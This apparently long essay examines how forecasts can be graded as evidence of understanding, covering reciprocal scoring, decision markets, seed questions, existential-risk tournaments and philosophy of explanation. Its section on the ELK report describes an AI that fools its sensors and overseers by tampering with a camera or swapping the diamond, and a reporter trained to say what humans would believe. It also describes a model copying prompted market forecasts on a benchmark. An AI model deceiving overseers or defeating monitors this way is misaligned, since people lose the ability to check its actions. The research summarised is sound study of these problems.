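That assumption fails when a forecaster has private knowledge. If she finds useful evidence in an obscure foreign-language article, using it will worsen her score unless the other team finds it too. For this reason, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of the other team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

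That remedy doesn't work for grading what an examinee has learnt from a private AI adviser. If the other team has never heard the adviser's explanation, an examinee who understood it scores best by leaving it out of her forecast. If the other team has also learnt from the adviser, both teams can score well by repeating the adviser's mistakes.

Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring people's reasoning, and comparing forecasts with several teams or with randomly chosen opponents. These measures make private deals harder, but they can't stop examinees from settling on an obvious answer such as 50%.

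The researchers tested the incentive with 1,284 people, who forecast ten outcomes less than four weeks ahead, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | How people won a prize | Error of the central estimate | Error across the full range |
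|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | Closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring improved the accuracy of central estimates about as much as scoring against real outcomes did, and slightly less when the researchers counted the whole range of each forecast. Both groups clearly beat the control group. But the participants were trying to match proven forecasters on subjects with plenty of public information, which is the easiest case for this method. The test also compared groups, whereas an exam requires each person's reciprocal score to be a good guide to that person's accuracy.

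In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, the median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, far below the actual number of just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although they put the difference at only about 15% on average.

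### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

Graders can also measure forecasting ability directly and assume that those who score well will forecast well. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a 2024 paper by Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, presents a one-hour test that they say explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy at forecasting a wide variety of events. The test covers skills such as using base rates, the frequencies of past events, and updating probabilities on new evidence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters identified in earlier tournaments.

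The test still requires some waiting because it includes real forecasting questions. Setti and colleagues, who studied these questions, had to know each outcome before they could measure accuracy, and the last questions they asked were a month from resolution.

The purely cognitive tests can be scored immediately. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.67 between forecasting accuracy and results on a set of these tests among 1,194 people. One of the most informative tests takes two or three minutes and measures *denominator neglect*, the tendency to prefer, say, nine winning tickets in 100 to one in ten.

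They also simulated an *adaptive* version, which uses each person's results so far to choose the next test. Scores on the first test alone correlated with accuracy at over 0.5, and testing beyond about an hour added little. Most of the tests distinguished better between weak forecasters than between strong ones. The tests would probably also predict accuracy less well in a class of doctoral students, whose reasoning abilities differ less than those of people recruited online.

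None of these tests shows whether someone has understood a particular explanation. A person who is good at probability puzzles will do well on them without having heard of the asthma drug, and should score about the same before and after the adviser's lesson. Someone who understood the lesson perfectly but is poor at probability might do badly. However well the cognitive tests predict accuracy in general, they contain no questions about asthma, so they can't measure what someone learned from the adviser.

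They can still help compare the adviser with a textbook. If everyone takes them before the lesson, the examiner can pair people with similar scores and randomly assign one of each pair to the adviser and the other to the textbook. A difference between the groups would then be less likely to come from a chance difference in general forecasting ability.

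## Questions that no outcome will settle

Provisional marks make sense when an outcome is expected, but some questions will never have one, or will have one too late to grade anybody. These questions fall into five kinds.

| Kind of question | Example | Why an outcome can't grade it |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened otherwise | Would this patient have had an attack last winter without the asthma drug? | The patient took the drug, and nobody can rerun the winter |
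| What is right or worth doing | Should a health service pay $5,000 a year to spare a patient two attacks? | Measurements show the cost and the effect, but not what the effect is worth |
| Events decades away | Will children who take the drug have more heart disease at 60? | The examinee needs a grade long before then |
| Very rare events | Does the drug kill one patient in a million or one in ten million? | Trials will almost certainly record no deaths either way |
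| Hidden facts with identical traces | Is the diamond in the vault, or is there a photo of it in front of the camera? | The camera shows the same picture in both cases |

Some of these questions resemble ones that can be answered. A randomised trial can't show what would have happened to one patient without the drug, but its control group does show how many attacks the treated group as a whole would have had. History has no control group. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, a 2019 interview, Philip Tetlock says that conservatives are sure the Cold War would have continued without Ronald Reagan, while liberals are sure it would have ended anyway. He compares this to running a clinical trial and making up the data for the control group.

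Forecasts of distant events can be graded if somebody keeps them for long enough. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So knowledge can improve forecasts over decades, at least on some subjects, but the 25-year forecasts from 1997 could not be fully graded until 2022.

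Even a large study barely helps to grade predictions about very rare events. If a drug kills one patient in a million, a trial of 10,000 patients has a 99% chance of recording no deaths. If it kills one in ten million, the chance is 99.9%. An examinee who is wrong by a factor of ten will almost always get the same near-perfect score as one who is right.

### What the sensors cannot show

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment in which an AI called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted images look good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond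 with a fake or tamper with the camera, and its predicted images would look just as good.

Suppose two examinees each give a 99% probability that tomorrow's image will show a diamond. One thinks the diamond is safe, and the other thinks a thief has taped a photo of it to the lens, an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). If the image does show a diamond, both get a Brier score of 0.0001. More questions about the camera's images wouldn't separate them, because someone can predict every sensor reading correctly and still be wrong about what is in front of the sensors.

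A different sensor might separate the rival beliefs. A scale under the pedestal would expose the photo because the two beliefs imply different readings on it, just as the two theories of the asthma drug imply different answers to the subgroup question. But a fake of the right weight would get past the scale too. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them, because they are deliberately planning for the worst case and a capable enough AI might find a plan that defeats every sensor. Lungs don't tamper with instruments, so a medical researcher can usually expect a new measurement to help.

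The worst case matters more when the adviser is an AI. To correctly predict what the camera will show after a theft, the predictor must in some sense have taken the tape into account. But an adviser could teach the examinee to make that prediction without mentioning the tape. The examinee would then get excellent marks while believing the diamond was safe.

Christiano and colleagues want to ask the AI directly whether the diamond is there. They consider training a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers such questions, on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the predictor has computed into human terms, while the other predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and the training contains no such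 cases if people label everything correctly. If people mislabel some cases, the second reporter fits the labels better.

### Questions that depend on a condition

An examiner can ask about the effects of an action before anyone has decided whether to take it. For example, the examiner could ask, "If the hospital adopts the drug by June, will its asthma admissions fall by at least 10% within a year?" The resolution criteria make the question void if the hospital doesn't adopt the drug by June.

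This uses up questions quickly. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, ten questions yield one score on average, and there is a 35% chance that they yield none. An exam that needs 84 scores would need about 840 questions. It helps to ask for two forecasts, one assuming the hospital adopts the drug and one assuming it doesn't, because one of them can always be scored.

Even when a forecast's condition is met, the outcome may also settle a different question from the one the examiner had in mind. Hospitals that adopt new drugs early may also be hiring more nurses, so their admissions might fall even if the drug did nothing. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes the probability of an outcome given that something happens from its probability given that somebody *makes* it happen. An examinee who knows which hospitals are well run could do well on the first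 kind of question without understanding the drug. Settling the second kind requires an intervention, such as a lottery that decides which hospitals get the drug first.

### When the forecast decides the action

The problem gets worse if the hospital uses the forecasts to choose between drugs. Suppose an examinee believes that the new drug has a 60% chance of meeting the hospital's target and the old drug a 10% chance. The hospital will use whichever drug gets the higher forecast, so the examiner can grade only that drug's forecast.

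| | Forecast for new drug | Forecast for old drug | Hospital chooses | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 10% | New drug | 0.24 |
| Misleading | 5% | 10% | Old drug | 0.09 |

The examinee gets a better score by disparaging the new drug, because the old drug's failure is easy to predict, but patients then get a worse treatment. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues trace the problem to forecasts for actions nobody takes, which can't be scored. Switching to another proper scoring rule generally doesn't help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, a decision maker can't reliably identify and take the best action without some randomness in the choice.

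The usual repair is therefore to leave something to chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a rule that gives every action a positive probability, with the highest probabilities going to the actions that look best. The score then takes account of how likely the chosen action was. Say the hospital picks the better-looking drug with 90% probability and the other with 10%, and the examiner divides the Brier score by the probability of the drug that was picked. The honest examinee's expected score is

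0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

The probabilities cancel, so the examinee no longer has a reason to care which drug the hospital favours. The misleading forecast of 5% for the new drug has an expected Brier score of 0.54, which brings the total to 0.63, so the examinee again does best by forecasting honestly.

The drawback is that scores depend much more on luck. If the lottery picks the old drug and it happens to meet the target, the honest examinee's score on that question is 0.81 / 0.1, or 8.1. If the hospital had given the old drug only a 1% chance, the score would be 81. The hospital must also be willing to use the worse-looking drug when the lottery picks it. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) points out that this is awkward for decisions about loans or construction projects, and few people would let a lottery decide whether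 to build a bridge.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making*, propose instead that a single expert recommend an action rather than predict the result of each one. They show that this can reveal the best action for a broad class of preferences. But an examiner learns much less from a recommendation about what the expert understands. For most exams, keeping the forecasts sealed until the hospital has made its choice is enough.

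### Worlds that can be run again

In a computer simulation, researchers can check what would have happened under different conditions. The US intelligence research agency IARPA used this in a programme called FOCUS. Analysts often review a failure, conclude that a different method would have prevented it, and treat that conclusion as a lesson. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was hardly any research on whether such conclusions are accurate. Since nobody can rerun real history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

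Tetlock, whose team took part, described one round to 80,000 Hours. AI players played *Civilization V*, a strategy game in which rival civilisations develop over thousands of years. Forecasters received a record of one game that showed the whole board, and had to say how the game would have gone if something had been different at, for example, turn 100. The organisers knew the answers. The teams were not allowed to use machine learning or run the changed games, because real analysts can't do so either.

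Some people who knew a lot about the game made poor forecasts, while others who knew little but applied simple statistical rules did reasonably well. Tetlock had expected strong players to forecast well and didn't know why some didn't. This is a warning for outcome-graded exams, because choosing good moves and predicting the effects of someone else's moves seem to be partly separate abilities.

The teams tried to improve on this with structured methods. McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, describe a five-stage process in which analysts start by gathering and evaluating information, then consider several possible paths before they forecast. They made five versions for five sets of counterfactual questions. IARPA says that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but its summary contains no figures.

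Lee and colleagues have since built something similar for testing AI models, based on the free game Freeciv. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts its state at intervals up to turn 270. To ask a "what if" question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 extra gold, and play on. They also propose running the same starting position many times and grading forecasts against the frequency of each result. In the 84-question example, the examiner would then see directly that the true chance was 70%, and most of the luck would disappear. Forecasts of rare disasters could be graded too, since the computer can play until it has produced plenty of them.

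It is much less clear whether skill in a simulation carries over to reality, which Tetlock called "the really big question". Across 30 AI models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between scores in their game and scores on real-world questions. This is encouraging, but it could reflect general ability. They also asked ten people 24 questions, and the group's combined forecast did about as well as giving every possible answer equal probability.

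A more basic difficulty with using a simulation to grade an exam on a disputed explanation is that the simulation follows the rules its programmers wrote. If they believe that the asthma drug relaxes muscles (mechanism B), their simulated patients will respond accordingly, and an examinee who correctly believes in mechanism A will fail.

### Checking answers against each other

Some sets of answers can't all be right, even when no correct answer is available. If an examinee gives the drug a 2% chance of causing a fatal heart attack and a 1% chance of causing death of any kind, at least one number is wrong, because the second event includes the first. Tetlock recommends such checks for very rare events. They catch contradictions but don't show how large the risk is. An examinee who answered 0.002% and 0.001% would fail the same check with estimates a thousand times smaller.

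Judgements of value or quality can be held to weaker standards. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) discusses two, consistency and discrimination. A good judge should treat similar cases similarly and different cases differently. The paper cites a study in which 27 family doctors estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice. The two estimates for the same patient differed by more than 20 percentage points 13% of the time, a flaw that can be seen without knowing which patients had heart failure.

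People who do well on these checks also tend to forecast well, at least in the group Mellers and colleagues tested. Superforecasters tied with or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on consistency, discrimination and coherence (agreement with the laws of probability). Most earlier studies had found only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. This is unsurprising, because an examinee who has learnt a false but consistent theory from the adviser can apply it without contradiction.

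### Seed questions

A bolder approach is to give more weight on unanswerable questions to people who have proved reliable on answerable ones. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, and risk analysts have used it on subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety. Experts first answer about ten *seed questions* from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will know them soon, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

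An expert's weight depends on how well their ranges match the true values and how narrow those ranges are. Suppose one expert's ranges contain nine of ten true values and another's contain only four. An expert whose ranges really were 90% reliable would capture four or fewer only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the second expert gets practically no weight. An expert who gives enormous ranges to be safe also gets less weight, because such answers are of little use. The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

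In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used 33 studies to test whether the weighted combination beats a simple average of the experts. Weighting won in 32 of them on the seed questions that had set the weights, but this proves little because the answers to those questions had been used to set the weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, weighting won in 26 of the 33. The gain came from narrower ranges, which matched the true values somewhat less well than the simple average's did.

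The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the method's advantage came largely from testing it on the same seed questions that set the weights. When he left out one seed question at a time and predicted its answer using weights from the others, weighting no longer clearly beat the simple average. Cooke replied that this test is biased against weighting. Leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who got it badly wrong, and the test then applies that higher weight to their answer to the same question.

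Both sides were testing whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. But the method is meant for questions without answers, and it is almost impossible to check whether performance on seed questions predicts performance on those. The assumption that it does is plausible when the seed questions closely resemble the target question, as when they concern past eruptions of the same volcano. It is much less plausible when an examinee who did well at predicting next year's trials claims to know what medicine will look like in 2100.

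### A test of the carry-over on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some evidence on that harder case. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted the answers to 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some of the outcomes would be known within two years, and others not until 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports how much the experts and superforecasters disagreed about the most distant outcomes.

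| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other. If near-term accuracy carried over to longer-term questions, the early results should have helped to decide whom to believe.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups made large errors, in different places.

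| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, in million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The superforecasters were closer on the two climate technologies. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue.

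The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than inaccurate ones.

One reading is that accuracy on near-term questions doesn't make someone better at estimating the risk of extinction. Predicting the price of hydrogen two years ahead mostly requires a sense of how slowly things change, while the risk of extinction depends on events without precedent. If that reading is right, weighting people by their results on the 38 questions would be pointless. It would also hardly change the combined estimate of the risk, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views.

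The other reading is that the test was too weak to find a connection. Luck has a large effect on scores when there are only 38 questions. If it accounted for 70% of the differences in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.16. Many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so skilled forecasters could score only slightly better than others. And people who disagreed about the risks often made the same near-term forecasts. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the finding that those most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Such questions are like the main result of the asthma trial, which both theories predict equally well.

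The second reading seems to explain the flat result better, but it means only that nobody has yet tested the carry-over assumption properly. Neither reading supports the worried or the unworried side. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are little evidence for their higher estimates of AI risk, because the forecasts covered only four closely related questions and fast progress is not the same thing as catastrophe.

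Other substitutes for the missing outcome lead to different conclusions. People who were good at predicting the other participants' views, the skill that peer-based scores reward, gave lower estimates of every risk. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. The same comments describe a survey in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

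A follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The next group of questions from the original tournament also resolves in 2030, which will show whether people who forecast well over eight years have different views of the long-term risks.

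## Whether accurate prediction shows understanding

Every exam described so far treats a good forecast as a sign of understanding. Philosophers of science have argued about this assumption since the 1940s. Some hold that explaining something and predicting it are almost the same ability, while others point to people who can do one without the other.

### The case that it does

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, give the strictest version of the link between prediction and understanding. They treat an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and facts about the situation, and whose conclusion describes what happened. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms too and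 rises, because it expands more than glass does.

Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether the argument comes before or after the event. Philosophers call this the *symmetry thesis*. It implies that an explanation is incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is incomplete because no one could have predicted the accident from that information alone. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel later argued that an explanation lets us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected.

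The thermometer would make a good exam question. Most people would probably say the mercury won't fall first, but someone who understands how heat spreads can predict that it will without having seen it happen.

The philosopher Henk de Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how it will behave. He doesn't require a strict derivation. His best-known criterion, quoted from his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Someone who sees that the mercury must dip meets this criterion even if they can't say by how many millimetres, but a student who can work out a program's output only by tracing every line doesn't.

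The reviewer notes that the criterion gives only a sufficient condition, so a theory could be intelligible without meeting it. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that a theory's intelligibility depends on context and can change over time. An intelligible theory can also be false, so de Regt separately requires explanations to be consistent and to fit the evidence, and an exam graded by outcomes tests whether they fit the evidence.

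In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong claims only that passing is necessary for understanding, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. His claim is false if people can understand something and still predict it badly. If people can predict well without understanding, then passing is not sufficient.

### Barometers and past frequencies

A falling barometer is the standard example of prediction without understanding. Douglas points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that one can deduce coming rain from a falling barometer in the form Hempel required of an explanation, although the barometer doesn't explain the rain. Hempel's account allows this because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* notes, it deals only with logical form and doesn't mention any physical connection. On an exam question about whether it will rain within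 12 hours, someone who only watches the needle and someone who understands low-pressure systems might both give an 80% chance and get the same score.

Past frequencies can produce even better scores. Suppose people taking an exam must predict, for each of 100 bridges, whether inspectors will close it next year. Inspectors have closed 5% of such bridges a year in the past. The adviser has explained that one type of cable traps salty water, which corrodes it. Ten of the bridges have that cable. During the year, inspectors close four of those ten bridges and one of the other 90.

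| What the examinee knows | Forecasts | Brier score | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% for every bridge | 0.250 | −0.202 |
| Only the past frequency | 5% for every bridge | 0.048 | 0 |
| The adviser's explanation | 40% for the ten bridges, 1% for the rest | 0.034 | 0.014 |

The *gain* is the baseline forecast's Brier score minus the examinee's, and the baseline here is 5% for every bridge. An examinee who knows only the past frequency of closures scores 0.048 but gains nothing. The informed examinee in the 84-question example expected a worse score, 0.21, but beat the baseline there by 0.04.

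When the examiner grades the gain, examinees can still expect the best mark by forecasting honestly, because they can't change the baseline's score. To compare different exams, the examiner can divide the gain by the baseline's score, which gives 29% for the examinee who understood the explanation. This percentage is less suitable as a mark because it can reward dishonest forecasts, as dividing by the standard deviation did.

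A gain over the baseline shows that the examinee knew something the baseline didn't include, but this knowledge might be only a more detailed frequency. Someone who had memorised "40% for bridges with this cable", without knowing about the salty water, would score the same as someone who understood the corrosion.

### Copied forecasts

Examinees can also do well by repeating somebody else's forecast. For some questions, the benchmark ForecastBench gives AI models the current forecast from a prediction market. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. The model submitted the exact market figure for 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. They conclude that the model was copying, which works because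 the markets are accurate but reveals little about the model's own ability.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would score by simply copying the market forecast in the prompt. On 3,175 resolved questions, that forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

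ForecastBench also gave its own models the same questions with and without the market forecast. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50 points. Submitting the market forecast unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models' changes to it lowered the score.

An examinee's gain should be measured against the best forecast that examinees could have seen. If the market price implies 30% and an examinee also predicts 30%, the gain is zero. This standard is strict because it gives no credit to an examinee who reached 30% independently. Dominus likewise warns that a forecast's closeness to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it.

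An exam is fairer if it withholds outside forecasts, as ForecastBench does on a separate leaderboard. A human exam would need a supervised room without phones, though examinees could still remember forecasts that the adviser supplied during the lesson. Choosing questions that no market covers is no longer enough, because AI systems can forecast the answers to almost any question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

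### Altered cases, reasons and varied questions

Questions about interventions can separate someone who understands a cause from someone who has only noticed a sign. Suppose a technician pumps air out of a sealed case around a barometer until the needle falls, on a day when the chance of rain is 20%. Someone who still trusts the needle forecasts an 80% chance of rain and has an expected Brier score of 0.52. Someone who knows that the needle only responds to pressure forecasts 20% and has a better expected score of 0.16.

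Few people would fail that question, but the same method works on less obvious ones. The examiner could ask for predictions on ten more bridges with the same cable, in a dry inland region where nobody salts the roads. The examinee who memorised "40% for this cable" will say 40%, while the one who understood the corrosion will say about 1%. If the adviser is right, their expected scores are 0.16 and 0.01 respectively.

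This works only for cases the lesson didn't mention. If the adviser had added that inland bridges are safe, the examinee could again answer from memory. A correct answer also doesn't show how deeply the examinee understands, since they may know that salty water damages the cable without knowing any chemistry.

The reasons people give for their predictions are weak evidence of understanding, because people can invent convincing reasons for almost anything. Douglas mentions Rudyard Kipling's children's stories about how the leopard got its spots, which describe a cause but lead to no successful predictions. The *Notre Dame* reviewer objects that such stories might even satisfy de Regt's requirements. Douglas also cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that the feeling of understanding can come entirely from hindsight and overconfidence. Failing to give a reason is also weak evidence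 that someone doesn't understand, since many of the people who predicted best in the experiment with peaks and valleys could not name the right pattern.

Examinees can instead state their reasons as conditional forecasts. For example, someone might give a bridge a 40% chance of failing, but only 2% if inspectors open the cable and find it dry. If the inspectors do find it dry, the examiner grades the 2% forecast. This tests whether the examinee knows what the forecast depends on, without anyone having to judge an essay.

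Asking many varied questions makes memorising even harder, but in principle someone could still predict accurately without understanding. In an example from *The paradox of predictivism*, a self-identified psychic makes a long list of precise predictions about a stranger's future, and every one comes true. Someone with that ability could pass any exam graded on predictions without being able to explain any of the answers.

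Philosophers have discussed a more extreme case, Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every fact and can predict everything. According to Douglas, Wesley Salmon argued in 1978 that we would still want explanations if we had the demon's powers, but later wrote that the demon would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas answers that people have limited minds and need explanations to organise a complex world and work out what follows from their theories. This is a good answer for a human examinee, because a person who does well on hundreds of unfamiliar, varied questions without outside help almost certainly has some way of working out the answers.

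### Understanding without prediction

The opposite objection is that people can understand things they can't predict. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains the past without predicting the future. A biologist may be able to explain why a bird has a thick beak, but can't predict what its descendants will look like in a million years.

Douglas replies that evolutionary theory makes many predictions, such as which fossils should lie in rocks of a certain age and how similar the genes of different species should be. For Douglas, a prediction is a claim about something the predictor doesn't know yet, even if it happened long ago. An exam could therefore describe a newly discovered island beetle that looks like a species on a distant continent but unlike the beetles on the next island, and ask which its DNA will resemble more. Someone who understands how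 species spread, and how unrelated animals can come to look alike, will choose the beetles on the next island.

Scriven's other well-known example is paresis, a brain disease that can develop years after a syphilis infection. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, but most of them never do. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the infection, yet could not have predicted that this patient would develop it.

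A probability can still express what the doctor knows, though that knowledge hardly affects the score. Suppose one person in ten has untreated syphilis, and 10% of those infected develop paresis. An examinee who understands the cause predicts 10% for the infected and 0% for everyone else, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.0090. Someone who predicts 1% for everybody has an expected score of 0.0099. The exam would need to cover about 1,500 people for this improvement to reach two standard errors.

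Asking the question in reverse, from effect to cause, is much more efficient. Suppose an old hospital file describes a patient with paresis, and examinees give the probability that the patient had syphilis. An examinee who understands that syphilis causes paresis says almost 100%. One who knows only how common syphilis was says 10% and, because the patient did have syphilis, gets a Brier score of 0.81.

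Chaotic systems are hard to predict for another reason: tiny differences at the start soon become large. A double pendulum, made of two rods joined end to end, is a simple example. Even an expert can't say whether the lower rod will point left or right a minute after a high release, so the expert and the beginner both say 50%. The examiner could instead ask whether two frictionless simulations, started a hundredth of a degree apart, will still match after several minutes. The expert will say probably not after a high release and probably yes after a very low one, because small swings stay regular. These are the kind of qualitative consequences de Regt has in mind.

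The same approach works when outcomes depend on pure chance. Douglas cites Norwood Russell Hanson's 1959 argument that quantum mechanics explains single events well but makes them impossible to predict. Nobody can predict with better than 50% accuracy whether a single radioactive atom will decay within its half-life. But an examinee who understands the theory can say there is about a 96% chance that between 4,900 and 5,100 of 10,000 such atoms will decay in that time.

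People who understand a theory can still predict wrongly because they lack a fact. Astronomers who applied Newton's laws correctly got the path of Uranus wrong because they didn't know that Neptune was pulling on it. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but there the law itself needed changing. A wrong forecast alone can't show whether a fact was missing or the theory was wrong, so the examiner should give examinees the relevant facts and test only what they do with them.

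By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis. Douglas thinks it failed because it required an explanation to predict the very event it explains. Douglas proposes instead that an explanation should lead to *some* new, testable predictions. If this is right, Armstrong's claim also holds only in a weaker form. Someone who understands a subject should be able to answer some new questions about it, but not every question an examiner might choose. A low score counts against an examinee only if a person who understood the subject would probably have scored higher.

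### Do language models understand the people they predict?

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when *Nature* published *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, the study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as pooled human forecasts. Bickley responded that a system that predicts people's responses doesn't necessarily understand their behaviour. He cited a warning by researchers Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett that AI can create "illusions of understanding", and pointed out that GPT-4 had estimated effects at about twice their real size.

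That error is weak evidence against understanding because, as taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* notes, human forecasters make it too.

La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) objects that GPT-4 only calculates which word should come next, has no life experience and doesn't feel inflation at the supermarket. But an economist can understand inflation without suffering from it, and the argument doesn't identify a question that the model would get wrong.

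Altered cases provide a better test. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the *interactions*, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a reward might make people work harder on dull tasks but not on interesting ones. A forecaster who knows only that rewards usually increase effort would predict the main effect and miss the interaction. The gap suggests that some of GPT-4's success came from general patterns, but it isn't conclusive, because interactions are often harder to reproduce with human participants too.

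Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) found larger errors when it had Claude Opus 4.6 answer nearly 300 survey questions as simulated Americans. The results differed from real survey results by an average of 12 percentage points. Only 3% of the simulated people had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% of real ones. Some of these errors may come from missing news rather than poor understanding, since a person who hadn't followed the news for a year might make them too. Pew also tested predictions of public opinion, whereas the *Nature* study tested predictions of effects. If a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 45%, a model that predicts a rise from 60% to 65% is wrong about public opinion by 20 points but right about the effect of the message.

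A model can also predict people's answers to questions that don't measure anything real. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires and predicted the average answers of 600 people. Its predictions correlated at 0.71 with the answers to the questionnaire based on a psychiatric manual, and at 0.85 with the answers to the one based on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 evidently knew how people tend to describe themselves, so its accuracy isn't evidence for astrology. The researchers caution that predicting average answers doesn't show that a questionnaire measures differences in personality.

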